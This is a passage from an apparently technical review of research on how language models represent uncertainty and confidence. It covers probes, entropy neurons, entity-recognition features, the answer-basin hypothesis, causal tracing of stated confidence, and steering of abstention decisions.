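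Sampling looks like a poor use of computing time on these benchmarks. For Gemma on MMLU-Pro, semantic entropy takes at least 55.6 extra seconds per question on a powerful graphics processor, and TokUR takes 11.4. S and mean entropy add less than a thousandth of a second once the model has answered. But S requires access to the model's hidden states and a one-time estimate of the Jacobian for each model.

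A linear probe trained on labels from the same benchmark is clearly the most accurate method in the table, at 78.5, but it does worse than mean entropy on a different benchmark. The simpler difference of means transfers better. It comes close to S when all answers are included, but falls behind when the answers have similar lengths. Labels are therefore worth collecting if they come from the task at hand. With a few hundred, a user could also turn the scores into probabilities. S needs this step as much as any other raw score, and Braun and colleagues warn that S is "not a calibrated safety detector".

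## Tests of what the decoded number tracks

A score can identify wrong answers without measuring how uncertain a model is. Hard questions lead to more errors, more varied answers and longer reasoning, so a score that tracks any of these will predict errors. To find out which one a score tracks, researchers need cases where these don't occur together. The most useful cases are wrong answers the model is confident in.

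Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on a wrong option in a four-way multiple-choice question, and 1% on each of the others. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, define the model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives the right option, which here is 0.01. They define *output consistency* as

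C = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy over the options and M is their number. C is 0 for an even spread and 1 when one option has all the probability. In this example it is 0.88, so a score based on consistency would rate the answer as nearly certain.

That rating accurately reflects that the model has settled on its answer, but it badly misestimates how likely the answer is to be wrong, and no single number can measure both accurately.

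Confident errors are not rare. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and drew three extra answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Hidden states may not help much with such errors, since a confidence probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) failed to detect "capability gaps" more often than near misses.

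### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Training adjusted a linear probe on the final hidden state and a small set of weights added inside each model. The test questions came from topics absent from the training data.

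The trained confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, however, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even on the many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option and so had an accuracy near zero.

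On arithmetic the pattern was reversed, with a higher correlation for accuracy (0.99) than for consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues suspected this was because the arithmetic topics are so similar. The test sums came from a category between easier and harder ones in the training data, whereas a medical specialty such as ophthalmology is a distinct topic.

To check, they tested every trained model on every dataset and subtracted the confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic scored +0.23 on arithmetic but −0.14 on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine averaged −0.13 across all the datasets. The further a question was from its 100 nearest training questions, the closer the confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

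Near the training data, the model seems to have learned which kinds of question it gets right. Elsewhere it relies on how concentrated its answers are. This may be why Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes generally did better on new datasets than probes trained on correctness.

All of this evidence is correlational. Because the training changed the models, it also shows what a model can learn to compute, not what an unmodified hidden state contains. But the consistency signal probably isn't just a copy of the output scores. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy.

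### One direction or several

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right, without changing the model itself. They trained a probe at every layer for each of 16 datasets. At the best layer for each dataset, the probes' accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 58% on GSM8K to 76% on two sets of factual questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

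Most probes did about as well as guessing on datasets they weren't trained on, and the cosines between their directions were near zero. The main exceptions were within mathematics and within factual recall, where a probe trained on one dataset often worked on another. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several types of uncertainty.

The low cosines are weak evidence for this. Errors might go with higher values of the first and second entries of an activation in one dataset, and of the first and third in another. The probes might then have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), whose cosine is only 0.1. But if the second entry hardly varies in the other dataset, the first probe still ranks that dataset's answers by the shared first entry. The failed transfer is better evidence, but Cohen and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy at a fixed cutoff. As in the earnings-call experiment,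 a shift in the readings between datasets would lower accuracy even if the ranking stayed good.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, gave models questions with a right or wrong answer attached and trained probes to tell which it was. They scored the probes by AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the answers, so shifting all its outputs by the same amount has no effect. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a further dataset, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, which moving the cutoff wouldn't fix. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

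Training on several datasets and testing on one that was left out worked much better:

| Model | TruthfulQA only | Several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

The left-out dataset supplied no labels, so the gain must come from something it shares with the others. Most likely, the directions for different datasets have a shared component plus parts specific to each dataset, and a probe trained on one dataset picks up mostly the specific parts. The question isn't settled, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites both recent arguments for a single direction and findings of several dimensions.

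Transfer also depends on the kind of task and the layer. Kale found no stable transfer of confidence estimates between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for error detection transferred far better from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, to TriviaQA than from TriviaQA to MNLI. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones. Early-layer probes can look almost perfect on statements without negation, but on the negated ones the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was near 0, meaning the probes labelled true statements false and vice versa. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

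Stated confidence may have yet another direction. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar in which this direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a probe for accuracy.

### Neurons that change the spread but not the answer

Some components make a model's output more or less confident without changing which token is most likely. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these *entropy neurons* work in GPT-2 Small and found them in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of a feed-forward network, and when active, it adds its own vector to the residual stream. Entropy neurons sit in the last layer and add long vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.

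These vectors affect the output because the model rescales the final state to a standard size before computing the token scores. Suppose the final state is (3, 4, 0) and the unembedding matrix ignores the third entry. The state has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an entropy neuron first adds 8.66 to the third entry, the length becomes 10 and the rescaled state is (0.3, 0.4, 0.87). The first two entries are now half as large, so every token score is halved. If the scores were 4, 2 and 0, they become 2, 1 and 0. The token probabilities change from 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the model looks much less certain even though the tokens are in the same order.

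Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing neurons at their average activation, once with the rescaling free to change and once with it held constant. For six entropy neurons, holding the rescaling constant removed much of the effect on the model's loss. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, it made no significant difference.

In another test, the model read passages whose second half repeated the first, which makes the next token easy to predict. Holding one entropy neuron at its average value from the first half during the repeat cut the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident. This slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right, but prevents a very large loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. Another group, *token frequency neurons*, moves the predicted probabilities towards or away from each token's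 overall frequency.

Predictive entropy therefore reflects general adjustments as well as how strongly the evidence in a text favors one token over another. An index that follows entropy closely may partly measure those adjustments.

### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is a study of whether a model shows signs of recognising the subject of a question. The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that responds mostly to known names and another that responds mostly to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan".

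Steering with the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refuse to answer about a famous player. Steering with the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The edits were large, about twice the length of the activations, but Ferrando and colleagues compared them with equally strong edits along random features. The unknown-name feature also made later attention heads attend less to the name, including some that normally retrieve facts about it.

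In 2025 Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. If they do so for a familiar name about which the model has no relevant facts, it may make something up. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an online post that describes this work, also reports that Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and that steering still worked on this false belief. A model can evidently recognise a name without having the right fact about it.

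Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in a Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 when read just before the answer. On ordinary web text, it is most active in sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". So it responds both when a text says that something is unknown and when the model is likely to get an answer wrong. If an index relied on this feature, a high reading on a news story could mean either that the facts are unknown or that the model lacks them.

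This is one feature in one small model, and Ferrando and colleagues chose it because it separated right answers from wrong ones. Still, it suggests that the two kinds of uncertainty may share part of their representation. Declining to answer may be a separate matter. *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

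### Separating uncertainty from error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, around confident errors. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU and computed the entropy over the four options for each question. They labelled the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain", and left out the rest.

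Then they compared sparse autoencoder features between groups. Features more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones relate to uncertainty. Features more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones relate to error. Some features passed both tests, and Patel and colleagues call these confounded. To find out what each type does, they suppressed features by setting them to zero. The results for Llama were as follows:

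| Feature type | Number found | Result of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | The worst single feature lowers accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Error only | 255 | Almost no change in accuracy for 68% of the 137 tested |
| Both | 102 | A selected 55 together raise accuracy by 1.1 points and cut entropy by 75% |

Patel and colleagues call the uncertainty features "functionally essential", which is too strong for the group as a whole. They tested 160 in Llama and could suppress 63 of them without loss of accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together hardly changed accuracy and lowered entropy by 0.38. The feature that does the most damage when suppressed is in the last layer, where an edit may change the scores of the answer letters directly.

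The error-only features may be inactive because many of them aren't really error features. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. When they divided answers at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that category, and most of the others moved into the confounded group.

The result for the confounded features is more solid, because Patel and colleagues selected them on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Suppressing random features had almost no effect. But suppressing the confounded features raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0%, a gain of about 77 of 7,021 questions, while average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205. A model that puts 96% of its probability on one of four options has an entropy of about 0.2 in natural logarithms. Because certainty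 rose far more than accuracy, the edit probably made the model's confidence much less trustworthy.

Three confounded features from layer 18 of 32 predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787. If the model answered only when these features gave at least a 60% chance of being right, it would answer 53% of the questions and get 81% of those right. The entropy of the model's output had an AUROC of 0.805, so the three features are available earlier but are no better at finding errors.

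### Erasing and steering a correctness direction

On TruthfulQA, however, Cho and colleagues found that probes on the hidden state of four models had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while scores based on the output had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64. Models often confidently repeat popular misconceptions on these questions, so the hidden state seems to contain information about confident errors that the output lacks. But on three ordinary datasets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true and reading the probability worked about as well as using its hidden state (0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.97).

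Cho and colleagues then erased the correctness direction from the activations of five models, and detection fell to an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.51. This shows that the probes depended on the direction, but not that the models use it, because the test measured how well a classifier can read the activations rather than what the models write.

Steering tests what the model writes. Without steering, Qwen2-7B's error rate on 617 TruthfulQA questions was 56%. It rose to 61% at a strength of −5 and fell to 52% at +5, a swing of 9.1 points before rounding. Steering along random directions changed the error rate by less than a point. Across six models, the swing was between 2.8 and 10.0 points. The direction does affect the answers, but even at +5 the model got more than half of the questions wrong, although the probe separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94.

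A swap experiment gives an upper limit on how many dimensions the signal needs. Cho and colleagues exchanged part of the activation between a right and a wrong example and checked whether the predicted correctness flipped. In the five models tested, swapping one to five dimensions gave the best results.

The probes in this study read answers that the researchers supplied, so strictly speaking they measure whether a given answer is true, not how uncertain the model is about its own answers. The wording of the supplied answers could also help the probes. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and the probe still worked on paraphrases (0.93), so it doesn't depend on exact phrasing. But true answers to trick questions may more often deny something ("nothing happens"), and paraphrases preserve that. Testing a classifier that uses only the words would show how much this matters.

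### The answer-basin hypothesis

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes for correctness, social bias or safety mostly measure how strongly the model favors particular answers, rather than the concepts themselves.

An *answer basin* is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, and its *mass* is their total probability. In the earlier example of ten answers about the capital of Australia, the estimated masses are 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. The concentration of the answers is

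0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

which is the chance that two independent answers agree. According to the hypothesis, the hidden state before an answer varies with concentration along one direction that all questions share. After an answer, it varies with that answer's mass along another. A probe for correctness then works because the model usually gives most mass to the right answer.

Yu and colleagues tested what probes track by training them on pairs of right and wrong answers, always labeling the right answer as positive. In one training set the model strongly preferred the right answers, and in the other it strongly preferred the wrong ones. They tested both kinds of probe on the same new questions, with four models and three datasets. As a baseline, they picked the answer whose words had the highest average log-probability. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes from the first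 set beat the baseline and probes from the second set did worse than it.

Other probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with labels for which one the model preferred, so no label identified a right answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, these probes picked the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline.

These experiments show that a probe labeled "correctness" can easily learn the model's preferences instead. Hidden states may still contain information about correctness. The training pairs had extreme differences in mass, so a probe would have learned to use mass even if a weaker signal for correctness was also there.

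The steering evidence is narrower, since it comes from Gemma-3-4B on two datasets. Yu and colleagues built one vector from the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding it favored whichever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong, so the vector seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference.

The hypothesis fits Yax and colleagues' finding on unfamiliar topics well, because concentration and output consistency measure nearly the same thing. It also fits Patel and colleagues' result that output entropy predicts errors slightly better than their best features. The poor transfer between datasets fits less well, since a direction shared by all questions should work across datasets. On TruthfulQA the wrong answers are often the favored ones, so a probe trained there should point the wrong way on other datasets. This could explain Mistral-7B's score of 0.39, but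 not the scores of the other seven models, which were all 0.50 or more.

Cho and colleagues' AUROCs on TruthfulQA are the hardest to explain. If their probes read only the model's preference, scores based on the output should separate the answers about as well, perhaps with the order reversed. But the lowest AUROC among those scores was 0.44, which reversing raises to only 0.56. Either the hidden states contain some information about truth beyond what the model prefers to say, or the probes can separate the answers by their wording. The comparison is only approximate because none of the output scores is exactly an answer's mass. A direct test would check whether a probe can still tell apart true and false TruthfulQA answers paired to have equal mass. In Yu and colleagues' plots for other datasets, right and wrong answers overlap more as the difference in mass shrinks.

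The hypothesis is another reason to suspect that Wang and colleagues' direction only tracks how strongly the model favors the word HIGH, although their investment test is evidence against this.

### Controls for an uncertainty index

A claim that a number read from activations measures uncertainty should be tested against simpler explanations. The easiest one to check is that the number tracks the wording of the text. A *lexical baseline* tests this with a classifier that gets the same texts and labels as the probe but sees only the words. It should be able to use every word, not just a short list of risk synonyms. If the claim is about the model's own uncertainty, the number should also be compared with the entropy of the output, which takes almost no extra work to compute and beat Patel and colleagues' three features.

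*Shuffled labels* show how much of a result comes from the procedure. The researcher assigns the labels at random and repeats everything, including the choice of layer. On a test set of 100 questions, half with each label, a useless probe will be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard error of 5 points. If a model has 32 layers and their errors are independent, the best layer will score about 60% by luck. Neighboring layers are similar, so the real gain from luck is smaller. It could still matter for a result such as Cohen and colleagues' 58% on GSM8K if they chose the layer using the test questions.

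A new domain should differ in subject and format, and it should include negated statements and common misconceptions. The researcher should report AUROC as well as accuracy at the old cutoff. If only accuracy falls, moving the cutoff will fix the index. If AUROC falls too, the direction doesn't transfer to the new domain.

*Matched difficulty* means comparing right and wrong answers of similar length, either to the same question or to questions the model gets right equally often. Length is matched because it predicts errors on its own. Matching on consistency is a stricter test. Among answers that the model gives at least 90% of the time, a score that tracks only consistency will barely separate right from wrong, while one that tracks correctness still should. For described uncertainty, a similar test matches texts on topic, tone and expected outcome, so that only the spread of possible outcomes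 differs.

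## Tracing where a model computes its confidence

After answering a question, a model can state how confident it is, for example "90%" or "Highly likely". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces such statements back through the network and compares two accounts of where they come from. In the just-in-time account, the model works out its confidence from the question and answer only when someone asks. In the cached-retrieval account, the model computes its confidence while it answers, stores the value in the activations at a nearby token and retrieves it on request. If the second account is right, a researcher can read the value after any answer, even if no one has asked for it.

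### The token after the answer

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model first answered each question. It then received a new prompt with the question and its own answer, and had to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each class counts as the midpoint of its range, so "Highly likely" (0.8–0.9) is 0.85. Gemma's choices separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

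The prompt has a fixed order: the question, the answer, a newline, the instructions about confidence, and a final colon after which the model states its confidence class. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the activation at the newline can't reflect the instructions that follow it. If that activation holds a confidence value that the model goes on to use, the model computed the value before it was asked for one. In the earnings-call experiment, by contrast, the question came before the statement, so the vector at the period may have been a provisional answer.

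### Steering, patching and averaging out

From the questions the model had answered correctly, Kumaran and colleagues took the 25 with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest. They used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a steering direction. Because all the answers were right, the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 6% or 15% of the activation's length.

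Adding the direction at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the direction lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but at later layers (30 to 35). Both accounts predict an effect at the colon, but only cached retrieval predicts one at the newline.

An edit in the middle of a network can disturb the output for reasons unrelated to confidence, so Kumaran and colleagues repeated theirs at control positions. The most useful control is the token right after the newline, which has access to the same question and answer. Steering there or at an earlier colon in the instructions didn't change the output. The stronger steering moved activations at the newline outside the natural variation between trials, although the researchers say all their edits stayed within it. The cosine similarity to the originals was 0.992 to 0.994,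 and the natural range is 0.998 to 1. But the same edit moved the control token about as far out of its own range without changing the output, so damage alone is unlikely to explain the effect at the newline.

Patching tests whether the newline's activation is enough to produce the stated confidence. The experimenters replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so that the model could no longer tell what it had answered. On 200 high-confidence trials, the stated confidence dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one position and one layer, and computed

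recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

At layer 25, restoring the activation at the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered −1.4%. If confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it only to about 0.24, so other positions or layers must carry the rest of the signal. Restoring the activation at the final colon after layer 30 recovered nearly all of the confidence, but this was almost guaranteed because the model turns that activation directly into its output.

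To test whether the model's stated confidence depends on the newline token, the experimenters replaced that token's activation with its mean over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the stated confidence, most of all at layer 25, while the same edit at the next token had no effect.

### Swapping activations between questions

These results could also occur if the newline held a summary of the answer and the model later judged its confidence from that summary. An edit would then change the confidence by garbling that summary. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the newline's activation from one question (the donor) into the run for another (the recipient). They used 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence recipients, and matched donors and recipients on question and answer length.

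Any swap brings in content from the wrong question, but that alone would have much the same effect whatever the donor's confidence. Donors whose confidence differs from the recipient's can therefore be compared with donors whose confidence matches it. Low-confidence donors lowered the stated confidence of high-confidence recipients more than matching donors did, and high-confidence donors likewise raised that of low-confidence recipients. The effect was strongest at layer 26.

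The newline thus holds information that carries over from one question to another and shifts the stated confidence. This information might be an estimate of confidence or something simpler that the model bases its confidence on, such as how familiar the topic is. Matching donor and recipient questions on how well known their subjects are would help distinguish the two.

### Blocking attention

To find the route, Kumaran and colleagues zeroed the attention from one position to another, which stops information from passing directly between them. They used a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and has few tokens between the newline and the final colon. They blocked attention in 12 neighboring layers at a time, on 500 trials.

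| Blocked route | Stated values that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to newline | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Newline to final colon | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Question and answer to final colon | about 10% | no peak above the control |
| Next token to final colon (control) | about 10% | – |

The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the newline, and from there to the final colon. It doesn't seem to reach the colon directly from the question and answer, since blocking that route had no more effect than the control. But the effects are modest. Cutting the link from the newline to the colon changed the value only 11 percentage points more often than the control did, and nearly four in five values stayed the same.

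In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the newline from the final colon, and cutting the link between the two had no effect. The tokens in between can apparently carry the information, because hiding the newline from every later token changed 20% of the stated classes. Hiding the whole answer from every later token changed 70%, and this fell to 40% when the answer was visible only to the newline.

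Kumaran and colleagues' results fit their more cautious conclusion, that cached retrieval is the dominant pathway but not the only one, better than their claim to rule out just-in-time computation. The results make it unlikely that the model computes its confidence at the final colon directly from the question and answer. But the instruction tokens also come after the answer, and some of them come after the request. The remaining 40% suggests that information taken from the answer at those tokens matters too, and the model may well do some of the computation there on request.

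### What the stored value contains

The simplest possible source of a model's stated confidence is the probability it gave to its answer. If stated confidence came from the same signals that produced the answer, it should depend on the colon just before the answer, because the final activation there determines the probabilities for the first answer token. Steering, patching and averaging out the activations at that colon did not change the stated confidence.

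The probabilities themselves also explain little. Kumaran and colleagues took six measures of the answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while the newline's activation at layer 40 explained a further 38.0%. The method, variance partitioning, fits one regression on the token-probability measures alone and another on those measures plus the activation. The increase in explained variance from the first to the second is the share that only the activation accounts for:

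R²(unique) = R²(both) − R²(probabilities) = 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38

The exact share seems to depend on how the regression is set up, since another analysis in the paper used a different penalty on large weights and explained about 75% of the variance from the newline.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra variance as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That is plausible, but the regression shows only that the activation contains information that these six measures don't. The mean log-probability also predicted correctness a little better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75. Much of the extra variance is therefore probably unrelated to whether the answer is right.

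*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) supports this suspicion. In this later study, Gemma 4 31B answered multiple-choice questions and then decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". A probe on the activation right after the answer predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet read anything about abstaining. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68, so most of the signal appears after the model has answered. The stored value is evidently closer to the model's readiness to stand by its answer than to the chance that the answer is right. Steering the model also changed how often it abstained.

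Only part of the stated number comes from storage. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied why two models with 3 billion parameters state high confidence in wrong answers. They measured the gap between each model's scores for high numbers such as 90 and low ones such as 10. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, produced much of this gap at the final position. On two datasets, removing the 3,000 most important connections between components, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the gap by 74% to 79%. The components responded to the answer largely regardless of whether it was right.

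Both findings can be true if late components raise whatever value they receive from the newline. However, Zhao and colleagues traced the components only on questions where replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one made it less confident. That selection favors components that are insensitive to correctness, although a separate control with substituted answers also suggested that the components are insensitive to it.

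### Other models and prompts

The newline also played a causal role when Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and when it answered mathematics problems and MMLU questions. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, but steering had weaker effects.

Magistral Small is a harder case because it reasons at length before it answers. Patching and swapping at the newline worked as in Gemma, but averaging out the newline had no more effect than averaging out the next token. Probing shows that the stated confidence becomes easier to read as the reasoning goes on, and is about as readable at the last reasoning token as at the newline. The model can therefore probably take the value from that last token when the newline is averaged out. Magistral also chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which leaves few low-confidence trials to compare.

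### Positions where confidence is readable but edits do nothing

The following table sets what a probe can read in Gemma against what edits do.

| Position | Is stated confidence readable? | Do edits change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | weakly | no |
| Newline after the answer | yes | yes, mostly at layers 21–26 |
| Next token | yes | no |
| Earlier colon in the instructions | yes | no (steering only) |
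| Final colon | yes | yes, mostly from layer 30 |

A researcher who only wants to read a model's confidence can use any position where the probe works. Far fewer positions work for steering, and a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show which ones. The clearest example is the token after the newline, which can copy the value from the newline, although later positions don't seem to depend on the copy. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports a similar result for features. Ablating those that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

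A model may use the information at a position even if removing it has no effect. In Magistral, averaging out the newline's activation had no effect, even though patching showed that this activation can change the stated confidence. When two positions hold the same value, removing it from only one may change nothing, so the experimenter has to remove it from both.

### Detecting errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, by some of the same researchers, tests whether the model uses the activation at the newline for more than stating confidence. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, then was shown each question with its answer and judged whether the answer was correct, and finally answered again. It judged 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be correct.

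A probe on the newline's activation at layer 30 predicted the model's verdict on the answer with an AUROC of 0.986, although the instruction to check the answer came after the newline. A combination of stated confidence, token probability and the answer's actual correctness reached 0.908. For wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the combination 0.715. These figures measure how well the model's verdict can be predicted, and that verdict is often wrong.

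The newline also contains some information about which errors the model can fix. About a third of the wrong answers that the model changed became right. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, which is weak but higher than the 0.475 for stated confidence and the model's other outputs. On MNLI, where the model chooses between three labels, the probe reached 0.862.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain these results. The researchers used 20 samples to estimate how reliably the model knows each answer, as in the work on P(IK). The newline still improved predictions of which answers the model would change and which second answers would be right.

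Patching gave a stronger result than it did for stated confidence. The measure was d′, which is 0 when the model confirms right and wrong answers equally often. Hiding the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the next token, or one further along, had no effect, although probes could predict the verdict from both.

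Averaging out the newline alone also had no effect. At layer 27, averaging out the last token of the answer lowered d′ to 0.82, and averaging out both lowered it to 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to hold the same signal, so averaging out the newline has a visible effect only when the answer's last token is averaged out too.

The researchers suggest that reasoning models may use such a signal to decide when to abandon a line of thought and go back. Testing this requires a confidence direction that works in the middle of a reasoning trace. Stated confidence tends to rise as the model approaches its final answer, so a direction built from high-confidence and low-confidence points might only separate late points from early ones. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by choosing both groups from the same parts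 of the trace. It concludes that position alone can't explain the confidence direction, although a slight difference in position remains within each part.

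## Steering decisions and stated confidence

Steering is easiest to evaluate when the model's output is a choice or a number, because an experimenter can count how often the model declines to answer, or average the confidence it states, without judging any prose. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered a model to test whether it uses its confidence to decide between answering a question and abstaining (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026).

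### An abstention experiment in four phases

The researchers converted questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, to multiple choice with four options. In Phase 1, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 of them without the option to abstain. The researchers calibrated the models' probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides all the token scores by a constant so that the probabilities match the observed accuracy more closely. They then used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. In a separate prompt, they also asked each model to state its confidence.

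Phase 2 added a fifth option, "5", for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. The confidence from Phase 1 predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. For Gemma and a question of average difficulty, the fitted curve is roughly

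P(abstain) = σ((0.38 − C) / 0.18)

where C is the Phase 1 confidence. At 38% confidence Gemma abstains half the time, and at 48% it abstains 36% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues call 0.38 the model's implicit threshold. Stated confidence improved the prediction further in all four models, although it separated right from wrong answers less well than the token probabilities did.

In Phase 4, which followed the steering experiment of Phase 3, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied that threshold from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but GPT-4o followed the instruction only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but according to the fitted curve it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording, so the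 researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one with which it always abstained at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can evidently follow such an instruction, but because the researchers chose the wording that produced this behavior, the result doesn't show how often it would.

### Pushing Gemma towards answering

For the steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues used activations at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt, just before Gemma gives its answer. They considered only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and ranked them by the margin

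m = (confidence in the best real option) − (confidence in abstaining)

The researchers chose 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials from the two ends of the ranking, balanced so that neither group favored a particular option number. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They scaled it to 3% of the activation's length, multiplied it by up to 2, and added or subtracted it at one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

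Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The paper compares these results with no steering, but not with steering along random directions of the same length. As in the earnings-call experiment, damage to the activations alone probably can't explain effects in opposite directions, but a random-direction control would have shown how specific the effect is.

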